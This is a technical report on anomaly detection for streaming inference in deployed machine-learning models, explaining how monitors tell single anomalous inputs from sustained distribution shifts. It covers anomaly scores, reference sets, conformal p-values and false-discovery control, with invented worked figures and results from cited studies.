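# Anomaly detection for streaming inference: telling anomalous inputs from distribution shift in deployed models

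## Anomalous inputs, sustained shifts and what a monitor can see

Anomaly detection for streaming inference means recognising unusual inputs to a trained machine-learning model while it is in use. In streaming inference, inputs arrive one at a time or in small batches, with no known end, such as card payments that a bank checks for fraud, scans from a hospital or frames from a road camera. Developers measure a model's accuracy before release on data like its training data, and the measurement holds only as long as the inputs in use resemble that data. Ordinary events can end this resemblance. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) gives the examples of a hospital replacing an imaging scanner and a camera lens degrading.

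Operators run a monitor beside the model, a program that looks for unusual inputs or patterns of inputs. An unusual input may be a one-off, part of a short disturbance, or the first sign of a lasting change in the whole stream. The difference matters because an operator might reasonably set a one-off aside for review, wait out a disturbance, and retrain the model after a lasting change.

### From input to late label

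When an input arrives, the monitor gives it an anomaly score, a number measuring how unusual the input or the model's response to it is. The monitor compares this score with a reference set, the stored data that count as normal. The model then makes its prediction and an action follows. For example, a bank lets a payment through, or a doctor receives a marked image. The correct answer, called the label, arrives last, if at all.

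*A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification* (2025) sorts labels into immediate, delayed and infinitely late. Fraud labels are delayed because a bank may take weeks to confirm that a payment was fraudulent, as Prati and de Faria (2026) note in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*. Lenders face a worse problem because they learn whether accepted applicants repay, but never whether rejected applicants would have repaid. The model's own decisions therefore determine which labels exist, and an error rate calculated from those labels alone can be misleading.

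While waiting for labels, the system has to keep a queue. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) describes one in which each entry holds the input, the prediction made on arrival and the time the label is due. When the label arrives, the system compares it with that original prediction, even if the model has since changed. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) calls the interval between decision and label the blind period. During this period, a monitor has only inputs, scores and predictions.

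All figures in this example are invented. A classifier, a model that assigns each input to a category, receives 50,000 inputs a day, or about one every 1.7 seconds. Of these, 50 are anomalous, an average of one in every 1,000 inputs, or roughly one every half hour. The monitor receives no indication of which inputs these are. If labels took thirty days to arrive, 1.5 million predictions would be waiting for them at any moment.

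### Anomalies, bursts and shifts

Let P be the distribution of normal inputs, which specifies how probable each possible input is. An anomalous input is a single input that does not come from P. *Challenges in anomaly and change point detection* (Olteanu, Rossi and Yger, 2022) quotes an older definition that is also about origin, in which an outlier deviates so much that one suspects a different mechanism produced it. Appearance alone does not establish whether an input is anomalous, because P occasionally produces a very odd input and an input from elsewhere may look ordinary.

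A burst is a run of anomalous inputs after which the stream returns to its earlier state. Statisticians call bursts "collective anomalies" or "epidemic changes". *Real Time Anomaly Detection And Categorisation* (Fisch, Bardwell and Eckley, 2020) uses the two terms interchangeably for a window in which the data leave their baseline. The inputs in a burst may each look normal on their own. Olteanu and colleagues give the example of a sensor that stops updating for a while and then recovers. Each repeated reading is a valid value, so the fault can be detected only from the repetition.

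A sustained shift is a lasting change in the distribution of the inputs or their labels. In the simplest version, which Liu and colleagues use, inputs come from a distribution P up to an unknown time t₀ and from a different distribution Q from then on. Olteanu and colleagues explain that data on both sides of a change point are normal, and each side looks anomalous only in comparison with the other. Many authors use "shift" for abrupt changes and "drift" for smooth ones, but usage varies, and "sustained shift" covers both.

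Satellite monitoring of forests illustrates the difference between an anomalous input and a sustained shift. Wendelberger, Gray and colleagues (2021), in *Monitoring Deforestation Using Multivariate Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection with Outliers*, follow the readings for single patches of ground in Myanmar. The record for one patch contains an outlier on 3 November 2017, which the filters missed, and a real loss of forest that began on 24 October 2019. Clouds and shadows that the filters miss can cause a large spike in the readings, which a detector may report as deforestation even though the forest is still there at the next clear reading.

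### The stream as a mixture

Real streams contain some anomalies even when all is well, and a formula can include them. Let A be the distribution of the anomalous inputs and a their share of the stream. Each input then comes from the mixture

(1 − a)P + aA.

For the invented classifier, a is 50/50,000, or 0.001. As long as a, P and A stay the same, anomalies keep arriving but the stream's distribution does not change.

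Now suppose a doubles, so that 100 anomalous inputs arrive each day instead of 50. Even if these are no stranger than the previous month's anomalies, the stream now has a new distribution, 0.998P + 0.002A. This is a sustained shift if the new rate lasts. Counting the anomalies would show the change, but scoring inputs one at a time would find no new kind of input.

Conversely, a test on a whole batch can find no shift even when the batch contains a few anomalies, because the other inputs dilute their effect. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, the documentation for a software library with detectors for batches and for single inputs, makes this point. In the invented stream, if scores run from 0 to 1, the 50 daily anomalies can move the day's average score by at most 0.001.

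Mixtures also describe gradual shifts. During a gradual change, inputs from the old and new distributions arrive mixed together, according to *Detecting Change Intervals with Isolation Distributional Kernel* (2022). The share from the new distribution, Q, rises from near zero to one, so the shift may at first look like a small increase in the rate of anomalies.

Whether a rise in the rate of anomalies counts as a change depends on the definition. *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also treats the stream as a mixture of a normal part and a contaminated part, but it lets the contaminated part take any form and vary from one input to the next, provided its share stays below a ceiling. Only a change in the average of the normal part counts as a change. With a ceiling of 1 per cent, the doubling from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent would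 not count. An operator who cares about the rate of anomalies needs the earlier definition, under which the doubling is a change, while one who regards anomalies as noise may prefer this one.

Tang and colleagues prove that, under the second definition, no procedure can reliably detect a jump in the average that is small relative to the permitted contamination, however much data it has. Contamination of arbitrary form could hide such a jump or imitate one.

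### Kinds of shift

A shift can change the inputs, the relation between inputs and correct labels, or both. In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, while P(Y | X), the probability of each label given the input, stays the same. DataEval's example is a vehicle detector trained mostly on clear daytime pictures and then used in heavy fog. The correct label for a truck is the same in fog, but the detector's training data included few such pictures.

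Concept shift is a change in P(Y | X). It can happen while the inputs stay the same, for instance when people revise their labeling standard. DataEval also mentions a new vehicle variant that resembles an existing class but belongs in another, so the model's old answer for that appearance is now wrong. Many authors add label shift, in which the classes become more or less common while the members of each class look the same as before.

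Real events seldom fit only one of these categories. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, give an example from medical diagnosis. A flu season changes how common a disease is, and at the same time mutations and partly effective vaccines can change its symptoms.

A monitor without labels cannot detect concept shift when P(X) stays exactly the same and the model does not change, because the model's predictions, its stated confidence and every score computed from them also keep the same distributions. Solozobov saw this in an experiment with about 590,000 transactions from a fraud data set, in which he introduced artificial shifts and withheld labels for simulated periods of 30 to 180 days. His combined indicators detected the covariate and mixed shifts in every monitoring window but missed the concept shift that left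 the inputs unchanged. The detection rate may not apply to other systems, since it comes from one data set and artificial shifts, but any monitor without labels would miss this kind of concept shift by definition.

Whether a shift does any damage is a separate matter. Podkopaev and Ramdas compare the model's risk, meaning its expected loss or error, before and after. With R_S for the risk on the original data, R_T for the risk on the data in use and ε for a tolerance fixed in advance, a shift is harmful when

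R_T > R_S + ε,

and benign otherwise. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) likewise takes the risk under nominal conditions as the benchmark and treats an excessive rise above it as harm. Suppose the invented classifier normally errs on 4 per cent of inputs, or 2,000 a day, and its owner tolerates one percentage point more. A shift is then harmful once it pushes the expected number of errors above 2,500 a day.

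A covariate shift can be harmful or benign. Fog that hides vehicles from the detector is harmful if the errors exceed the tolerance. A change of lighting that alters the pixels but not the accuracy of the predictions is benign, even if it is obvious in the data. Podkopaev and Ramdas also simulate a benign label shift, in which one of two well-separated classes falls from 70 to 30 per cent of the stream. The shift is benign because a model that could tell the classes apart before the change still can afterwards.

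### Evidence, flags and alarms

A monitor starts from a null hypothesis, the assumption that nothing unusual is happening. For a single input, the null hypothesis is that the input comes from P, and for the stream, it is that the distribution has not changed. The monitor then measures how surprising the data would be if the null hypothesis were true.

A p-value expresses that surprise as a probability. Olteanu and colleagues imagine an instrument that measures a quantity whose true value is 100, with normally distributed random errors that have a standard deviation of 1. A reading of 103 has a p-value of 0.0013, because the instrument gives a reading that high or higher only 0.13 per cent of the time. A reading of 105 or more occurs less than once in three million measurements. A small p-value means that a reading is strange, but it is not the probability that the reading is anomalous, which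 also depends on how common anomalies are.

The figures also depend on the assumed error distribution. If the errors follow a Laplace distribution with the same spread, which makes extreme values more likely, a reading of 105 or more occurs more than once in 2,500 measurements. Monitors can avoid assuming a distribution by ranking each new score among those in the reference set.

In this report, a flag is a monitor's decision to treat one input as anomalous. An alarm is a decision about the stream, made when a detector's evidence for a shift crosses its threshold. An alert is a message sent to a person or a control system to prompt action on flags or alarms. The invented monitor might raise dozens of flags a day, send one alert that lists them, and go months without an alarm.

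A false alarm is an alarm raised while the null hypothesis is true. The detection delay is the number of inputs between the start of a shift and the alarm. Lowering the threshold shortens the delay but causes more false alarms, and no threshold eliminates both.

### Why the monitor has to wait

A lone anomaly and the start of a shift look the same at the first strange input. In an example from Fisch and colleagues, the data leave their baseline at observation 101, and the method requires at least five observations for a collective anomaly. At observation 104, it classes the four strange values as separate single anomalies. At observation 105, it reclassifies them, together with the new value, as one collective anomaly.

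Suppose that the inputs to the invented classifier shift about once in 100 days, or once in 5 million inputs, and that every input after a shift looks anomalous. Suppose also that ordinary anomalies occur independently, in one of every 1,000 inputs. When the first anomalous input arrives, a lone anomaly is 5,000 times as probable as a shift that starts at that moment. If the next input also looks anomalous, the odds against a shift drop to 5 to 1, because the chance of a second independent anomaly was only 1 in 1,000. A third in a row makes the odds 200 to 1 in favour of a shift.

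Subtler shifts take far longer to show. Sargun and Koksal (2019), in *Separating an Outlier from a Change*, cite a classic result by the statistician Gary Lorden on the least possible delay. Let γ be the average run length, the expected number of inputs before a false alarm when nothing has changed. For large γ, even the best detector has a worst-case average delay of about

ln γ / D,

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from P, measures how much evidence one input from Q supplies on average. The bound holds even if the detector's designer knows Q in advance.

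Suppose the hypothetical monitor identifies anomalies perfectly and its owner accepts one false alarm in 100 days, so γ is 5 million. If a shift makes every input anomalous, the formula gives a delay of about two inputs. If the shift doubles the daily anomalies from 50 to 100, the delay is about 40,000 inputs, or most of a day. The smaller shift takes longer to detect because the usual daily count of 50 varies by about seven in either direction by chance, and it takes many inputs to distinguish a real rise from that variation.

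Some owners want a stricter guarantee that the probability of ever raising a false alarm stays at a small fixed value, however long the monitor runs. Liu and colleagues prove that the detection delay must then grow with the logarithm of the time the stream ran normally before the shift, even when P and Q are both known.

Bursts make the wait longer, because the odds above assumed that anomalies arrive independently, and those in a burst do not. Forty strange inputs in a row may be a burst or the start of a new regime, and only later inputs can show which. Waiting also has drawbacks, as Fearnhead and Rigaill (2016) show in *Changepoint Detection in the Presence of Outliers* with readings from a borehole probe. The drillers want to know at once when the rock changes so that they can adjust the drill, but the probe sometimes malfunctions and briefly gives very low readings. A method that ignores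 these lapses has to set a minimum length for a new layer, and it is then likely to dismiss a thinner real layer as a run of bad readings.

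## Choosing what to score and what to compare it with

How soon a monitor detects a change depends on how strongly the change affects its anomaly score. The builder therefore has to decide what to measure about each input and which stored measurements count as normal.

### Four places to look

An aircraft might use a camera and a model to find the runway. A monitor could check the operating conditions, such as the aircraft's position and angle, or the raw picture, which may be too dark or blurred. It could also check the features, which are the lists of numbers that each layer of the model computes from the picture, or the model's output and confidence score.

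The operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions a system is designed to operate in. The simplest ODD monitor checks each reading against its own permitted range, but this ignores combinations of readings. For example, a car's smallest turning radius depends on its speed, so a speed and a turning radius can each be in range but impossible together.

Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, build the permitted region from recorded conditions instead. Each recorded condition xᵢ contributes a value αᵢ(x), which equals 1 at xᵢ and fades towards 0 with distance. The combined affinity is

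α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x))(1 − α₂(x)) … (1 − α_N(x)),

which is high when x lies close to at least one recorded condition. An ODD monitor of either kind misses anything that the list of conditions leaves out. If no instrument reports visibility, for instance, fog goes unnoticed.

Measurements of the raw input, such as brightness, can reveal fog or a failing camera. They do not depend on the model, so they keep their meaning when developers replace it. But they miss changes in content, because a picture of an unknown object can have ordinary brightness.

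### Scores from the model's output

For each class c, a classifier computes a number f_c(x), called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_c(x) = exp(f_c(x)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x)).

The maximum softmax probability is the largest of these, and the matching anomaly score is

s(x) = 1 − max_c p_c(x).

The idea is that a model tends to be less sure of the class when an input is unlike its training data.

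Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object that doubt about an input's class is different from doubt about its origin. A classifier of cats and dogs may confidently label an aeroplane a cat if the aeroplane shares the features that separate cats from dogs. An ordinary photograph that shows several objects leaves the model unsure which label to give. In their tests, confidence-based scores separated such photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random unfamiliar input as stranger than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 0.5.

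Energy uses the same logits but keeps information that softmax discards. In its simplest form it is

E(x) = −log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x)),

and high energy means strange. The reason for using it is that ordinary classifier training pushes energy down on the training data. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. As an invented illustration, logits of 12 and 4 give the same confidence as logits of 9 and 1, about 0.9997, but the energies are about −12 and −9.

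*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) compares softmax confidence with energy for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The confidence was 1.0 for a familiar picture and 0.99 for a picture of a house number, while the energies were −11.19 and −7.11, which are much easier to tell apart. Across six sets of unfamiliar images, a threshold that accepted 95 per cent of familiar inputs also wrongly accepted 51 per cent of the unfamiliar ones when applied to softmax confidence and 33 per cent when applied to energy.

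Energy still fails when an unfamiliar input produces a large logit for some class. Li and colleagues tested softmax confidence, energy and two related scores on 14 image models. With the same kind of threshold, the scores accepted more than 60 per cent of unfamiliar inputs on average. In the invented stream of 50,000 inputs a day, a monitor with the same error rates would flag about 2,500 normal inputs and catch about 20 of the 50 anomalies each day.

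### Distances between features

Feature-based scores measure how far an input's features, e(x), lie from those of earlier inputs. For the Mahalanobis distance, the developer computes the average features μ_c of each class and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how the features usually vary. The score is

s(x) = min_c (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c).

Inputs of one class tend to form a cluster, and Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to deviations in directions where the cluster is narrow.

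The nearest-neighbour score needs no assumption about the shape of the clusters. As *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes it, the score is the distance from an input's features to the k-th nearest features in the stored data:

s(x) = ‖e(x) − e₍ₖ₎‖.

A normal input should have at least k close neighbours. To check this, the monitor has to store and search many sets of features. If the store holds k similar anomalies, the next one like them will look normal.

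Both distances miss differences that the model never learned to represent. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The network had never needed to tell cats from dogs, so their features overlapped, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

A second problem is that features irrelevant to the anomaly add noise to the distance. When Li and colleagues kept only the most useful directions for detecting a given kind of unfamiliar image, the AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they needed examples of the unfamiliar images to find those directions, and the best directions for one kind worsened detection of others. An operator who does not know what the next anomaly will look like cannot select directions this way.

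### Rebuilding or forecasting the input

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input to a few numbers and then tries to rebuild it. If x̂ is the rebuilt version of an input with n values, the reconstruction error is

s(x) = (1/n) Σⱼ (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)².

A network that has practised only on normal inputs should rebuild them better than anomalies.

Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, show why scoring inputs by reconstruction error can fail badly. Suppose every normal input is a pair of equal numbers between 0 and 10. A linear autoencoder can store each pair as one number and rebuild it perfectly. It will also rebuild (1,000, 1,000) perfectly and give it a score of zero, while (5, 6), which is much closer to the normal data, scores 0.25. Bouman and Heskes prove that every linear autoencoder trained to its optimum gives a score of zero to some points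 arbitrarily far from the normal data, and they find similar behaviour in experiments with non-linear autoencoders.

For a time series, the monitor can instead compare each new value X_t with a forecast X̂_t made from earlier values. The forecast residual is

s_t = |X_t − X̂_t|.

If the forecaster has learned the normal pattern, a large residual means something unexpected happened. This can catch a temperature that is ordinary in July but strange in January, which a fixed range for the whole year would miss.

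A forecaster that no longer fits the stream produces large residuals even for normal values. Wette and Heinrichs (2024) tested this in *OML-AD* on about 150 years of Australian weather records, creating anomalies by converting some temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit. They measured success with the F1 score, which combines the share of anomalies found with the share of flags that are correct and has a maximum of 1. On the Sydney data, a forecaster fitted once to the first 800 values scored 0.13, one refitted every 800 values scored 0.62, and one updated with every new value scored 0.95. Wette and Heinrichs chose the threshold that gave each method its best F1 score, so an operator without labelled anomalies should expect lower scores.

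Continual learning works well for detecting single anomalies, but it makes lasting changes harder to detect because the residuals shrink again once the forecaster has learned the new pattern. An operator who also wants to detect sustained shifts could keep a second, frozen forecaster and watch its residuals.

### Scores for text

Services built on language models can use versions of the same scores. To compute an embedding distance, the monitor turns each request into a vector and measures how far it is from the vectors of earlier requests. Which anomalies this score misses depends on the embedding. An embedding that groups texts mainly by topic may place a harmful request close to a harmless one on the same subject.

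Token likelihood uses the probability that a language model gives to each token, a word or part of a word, after the tokens before it. For a text of n tokens, the score is

s(x) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁).

Text that is hard for the model to predict gets a high score. The score may therefore be high for a routine request full of product codes and low for a fluent request on a topic new to the service.

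Li and colleagues illustrate the underlying difficulty with two bell curves of the same width, one for normal numbers, centred on 0, and one for anomalous numbers, centred on 2. A perfect model of the normal numbers rates −2 and 2 as equally unlikely. But the anomalous curve is about seven times as high as the normal one at 2 and only about one four-hundredth as high at −2. To separate the two cases, the monitor would also need information about the anomalies.

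They also tested confidence-based scores on text. Their classifier, a version of the language model BART, decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and was right on 96.3 per cent of pairs from its own data set. Thresholds that accepted 95 per cent of familiar pairs also accepted more than 95 per cent of pairs from one unfamiliar data set and more than 92 per cent from another. Random scores would also accept 95 per cent, so the confidence-based scores were close to useless here. The test is weak evidence about monitors for chat assistants, because it did not cover embedding distance or token likelihood and because requests to an assistant vary far more than sentence pairs.

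### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions

Many operators want a monitor mainly to stop wrong predictions, and they use unfamiliarity as a proxy for error. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that this can mislead, because a model generalises to some unfamiliar inputs and gets some familiar ones wrong. They call the set of inputs on which a model is correct its scope.

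Brightened photographs illustrate the first case. An image classifier was right on 93.7 per cent of ordinary test pictures, and on 80.4 per cent after Guérin and colleagues doubled the brightness. A monitor that rejected every brightened picture would throw away about four correct predictions for each error it stopped. At four times the normal brightness, accuracy fell to 37.9 per cent, so rejecting the pictures would make more sense.

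To measure the opposite case, they simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs by using the known source of each image. In 18 trials, the unfamiliar images belonged to classes the model had not been trained to recognise, so it was bound to be wrong on them. The detector still caught a median of less than 93 per cent of the model's errors, because the model also misclassified some familiar images. It caught an even smaller share when the unfamiliar images were distorted or maliciously altered versions of familiar ones.

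These trials contained far more unfamiliar images than most real streams do. The invented classifier makes 2,000 errors a day and receives 50 anomalous inputs. Even if it were wrong on all 50, a perfect anomaly detector would catch only 2.5 per cent of its errors.

Unfamiliarity is still worth measuring to detect that the stream has changed or that the system is operating outside the conditions its developers tested. Guérin and colleagues recommend judging a monitor meant to stop individual errors by the errors it catches on labelled data. They compared six monitors in 54 settings and found that the monitors ranked differently when scored on detecting unfamiliar inputs than when scored on detecting errors.

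### Three kinds of monitor on a landing approach

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) divides monitors into three kinds and tests them together on runway detection. An operational design domain (ODD) monitor checks whether the system is within its stated operating conditions. An out-of-distribution monitor examines only the inputs and information recorded with them, and looks for inputs that are within those conditions but unlike the training data. An out-of-model-scope monitor looks for signs of error in the model's features or outputs.

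Under this division, softmax confidence, energy, Mahalanobis distance and nearest-neighbour distance are all out-of-model-scope scores, although most of the literature calls them out-of-distribution scores. Dario and colleagues reason that a strange feature may come from a strange input or from the model processing a normal one incorrectly, and the score does not distinguish the two cases.

The experiment used a small object detector, YOLOv5-n, trained to find runways in synthetic pictures made with Google Earth Studio. The operational design domain (ODD) monitor checked the aircraft's position and angles against a landing cone extending from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles before the runway. The out-of-distribution monitor measured brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) and the amount of edges, and rejected a picture if any of the four was extreme compared with the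 training pictures. The out-of-model-scope monitor drew boxes around the features of correct detections and rejected a detection whose features fell outside them.

They tested the monitors on 2,212 pictures of 79 runways that the detector had never seen. A picture counted as an error if the detector missed the runway, placed it too inaccurately or reported one that was not there. Without a monitor, the detector erred on 20.2 per cent of the pictures. The first three columns of figures below are shares of all pictures, and the last is calculated from them.

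| Monitors in use | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct outputs rejected | Error rate among accepted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| ODD and out-of-distribution | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| ODD and out-of-model-scope | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
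| Out-of-distribution and out-of-model-scope | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 18.0% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Dario and colleagues stress that the monitors complement one another, since all three together caught nearly half of the errors and each alone caught less than a quarter. But the three also rejected 41 per cent of the pictures. Rejecting the same number at random would have caught errors on about 8.2 per cent of all pictures, not far below the monitors' 9.7 per cent. The pictures that passed all three monitors were only slightly safer than the whole set, and the model was wrong on 17.7 per cent of them. The out-of-model-scope monitor did most to lower that rate, which fits the argument of Guérin and colleagues that a monitor meant to catch errors should look for errors. Dario and colleagues judge that the monitors reject too many correct outputs for use in safety-critical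 systems.

A second experiment used the same pictures, damaged with excess brightness, two kinds of blur, fog and random noise, each at three strengths. The ODD monitor could not help because the aircraft's recorded position and angles stayed the same. With medium defocus blur, the detector erred on 42.1 per cent of the pictures. The out-of-distribution monitor caught all of these errors, but only by rejecting every picture. The out-of-model-scope monitor caught errors on 9.4 per cent of the pictures.

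The out-of-distribution monitor missed most of the detector's errors on pictures with medium frosted blur, which imitates a view through frosted glass. The detector erred on 38.6 per cent of these pictures, and the monitor caught errors on only 6 per cent. It rejected about 19 per cent of them, the same share as of the undamaged pictures, so the blur had hardly moved the four properties outside their usual ranges. A different measure of sharpness might have caught the blur, but the designer would have had to think of it beforehand.

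### Choosing the reference set

The training data are a poor reference set for any score that comes from the trained model. Training adjusts the model to those examples, so it is more confident and accurate on them than on new inputs of the same kind. The image classifier of Guérin and colleagues was right on 99.7 per cent of its training images and 93.7 per cent of test images. Many normal new inputs will therefore look anomalous if their scores are compared with training scores.

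Suppose the owner of the invented stream sets a threshold that 1 per cent of training scores exceed, and so expects about 500 flags a day. If 3 per cent of normal new inputs exceed it, the monitor will flag about 1,500 a day even though nothing has changed. The owner can avoid this by holding out some normal data from training and using its scores as the reference. Christensen and colleagues set their threshold this way, after fixing the share of normal conditions they are willing to exclude by mistake.

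The held-out data also must not contain near-copies of the training data. Dario and colleagues put all pictures of a given runway in either the training set or the validation set, because pictures of the same runway are so similar that a random split would put nearly identical ones in both. A hospital would similarly need to keep all scans of one patient in the same set.

The reference set should match the conditions in which the model will work. Dario and colleagues checked their 12,212 training pictures against the stated landing cone and removed all but the 7,868 that lay inside it. If they had kept the others in the reference set, an approach from outside the cone could have counted as normal.

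Whether to remove inputs that the model misclassifies depends on what the monitor is for. Guérin and colleagues found that leaving misclassified training images out when fitting a monitor raised the average share of errors caught from 75 to 77 per cent, with almost no loss of precision. But a monitor for distribution shift needs those inputs in its reference set. The invented classifier errs on 4 per cent of inputs in normal operation, so a reference set without them would make an ordinary day look like a shift.

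The rarer the event the owner wants to recognise, the more scores the reference needs. Methods for flagging single inputs rely on the conformal p-value, which is the rank of a new score among the stored ones, written as a fraction. With 1,000 stored scores, on average only one lies beyond the true one-in-1,000 level, and about 37 per cent of sets that size have none beyond it. With 100,000 scores, which is two days of the invented stream, about 100 lie beyond that level, give or take 10, so the threshold is much more stable.

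Two days of traffic may provide enough inputs for a reference but still cover too short a period. A reference gathered in July can make normal December inputs look anomalous, so the period should include every regular cycle that affects the inputs, whether daily, weekly or yearly. But if a whole year is pooled into one reference, a reading typical of January passes as normal in July. Using a separate reference for each season avoids this, as does a forecaster with a yearly cycle, such as the 52-week cycle Wette and Heinrichs used for temperatures.

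Subgroups raise the same problem. Suppose 5 per cent of the invented inputs come from an older scanner whose normal pictures tend to score higher. A pooled threshold that flags 1 per cent of all inputs, or 500 a day, might flag 200 of the 2,500 from the old scanner and 300 of the other 47,500. The old scanner's inputs would then be about 13 times as likely to be flagged, although they are all normal. A separate reference for the old scanner would correct this, but collecting 100,000 scores from it would take 40 days.

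A reference taken from live traffic also contains anomalies. One day of the invented stream includes 50, and if these have the highest scores, a threshold meant to flag one input in 10,000 will fall among their scores, so the monitor would flag only about five of the next day's 50 anomalies. In *Extended Framework and Evaluation for Multivariate Streaming Anomaly Detection with Machine Learning*, Koch, Petry and Werner tested a method that favours inputs with low anomaly scores when it decides what to keep, and compared it with keeping the latest inputs or a random sample. The method improved detection in many of their tests, though not with every model. But it may also discard rare normal inputs, which the monitor will then flag when they return. If people can check the highest-scoring inputs by hand before the monitor starts, they can remove the real anomalies and keep the rest.

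## Flagging single inputs at a known error rate

Anomaly scores have no natural cut-off between normal and anomalous inputs, so the monitor's owner has to choose a threshold. Conformal p-values let the owner choose one with a known false-alarm rate, which is the fraction of normal inputs that will cross the threshold by chance.

### From a score to a p-value

Suppose the reference set holds n scores from normal inputs that played no part in training, and that high scores mean strange. For a new input with score s, the conformal p-value is

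p(s) = (1 + number of reference scores ≥ s) / (n + 1).

This example uses nine invented reference scores: 0.08, 0.11, 0.15, 0.19, 0.22, 0.27, 0.34, 0.41 and 0.58. If a new input scores 0.45, one reference score is at least as high, so the p-value is (1 + 1)/10, or 0.2. If it scores 0.93, no reference score is as high, so the p-value is (0 + 1)/10, or 0.1.

If the new input is normal, its score and the nine reference scores are ten draws from the same distribution, so the new score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. It ranks first with probability 1/10, which gives a p-value of 0.1, and first or second with probability 2/10, which gives a p-value of at most 0.2. In general, a normal input gets a p-value of u or less with probability at most u. A monitor that flags every input with a p-value of 0.01 or less will therefore flag, on average, at most 1 per cent of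 normal inputs.

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022) emphasise in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that the method works with scores from any model, however complicated. With a poor score, the rate of false flags stays at the promised level, but the method catches few anomalies.

The ranking argument assumes that the n + 1 scores are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but exchangeability is a weaker condition than independence, and it is the one conformal methods need (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*). For example, cards dealt from a shuffled pack are exchangeable even though each card changes the odds for the next. Temperatures that rise through the morning are not exchangeable, because the latest reading is more likely than the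 others to be the highest.

With n reference scores, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), which an input gets when it scores above all of them. To flag inputs at a threshold of 0.0001, a monitor therefore needs at least 9,999 reference scores. With only 999, even the most extreme input gets a p-value of 0.001, and so does about one normal input in a thousand. Bates and colleagues add that a method with an accurate model of the data may detect more anomalies when they are few but extreme.

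### The error rate for one reference set

The guarantee so far is an average over the reference sets that an owner might have collected, but the owner has only one. If that set happens to contain too few high scores, the monitor will flag too many normal inputs every day until someone replaces the set.

Bates and colleagues use a known result that gives the exact distribution of the true false-flag rate across reference sets. If the monitor flags p-values up to k/(n + 1), where n is the number of reference scores, the rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. With 9,999 reference scores and a threshold of 0.0001, k is 1, and the invented stream would produce an average of five false flags a day. But about one reference set in seven would average more than ten a day. With 99,999 reference scores and the same threshold, k is 10, and only about one set in 200 would average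 more than ten.

Bates and colleagues replace each p-value with a larger one to get a guarantee for the particular reference set in use. For every rank k, they calculate an upper limit b_k on the true false-flag rate, chosen so that all the limits hold at once for at least a share 1 − δ of reference sets. A p-value of k/(n + 1) is then replaced by b_k. With 1,000 reference scores and δ = 0.1, one version of the method raises 0.025 to about 0.038 and the smallest p-value, 0.001, to about 0.0046. The owner can then be 90 per cent confident that the monitor's false-flag rate is no higher than stated, whatever the threshold.

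This confidence requires more data. In the same version of the method, flagging at 0.0001 takes about 46,000 reference scores instead of 9,999.

### Why most flags can still be wrong

Most flags can be wrong even when the false-flag rate is low. At a threshold of 0.01, the hypothetical monitor flags about 500 of the 49,950 normal inputs that arrive each day. If it also catches 40 of the 50 anomalies, only about 7 per cent of its 540 flags are right, and staff would review more than 12 normal inputs for every anomaly.

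If a is the share of anomalies in the stream, c the share of them that the monitor catches and u the threshold, the share of flags that are right is

ac / (ac + (1 − a)u).

With a = 0.001, the first term is tiny, so u must be too. For 90 per cent of the flags to be right, the monitor could raise only four or five false flags a day, which requires a threshold of about 0.00009. A threshold that strict might also miss some of the 40 anomalies.

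The owner cannot calculate the right threshold in advance because a and c are unknown. Methods that control the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are wrong, instead adjust the threshold based on the p-values that arrive.

### Controlling false discoveries in a batch

If flags can wait until the end of the day, the monitor can use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which dates from 1995. It sorts the m p-values in the batch from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

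p₍ₖ₎ ≤ kα/m,

where p₍ₖ₎ is the k-th smallest p-value and α is the target false discovery rate. It then flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values.

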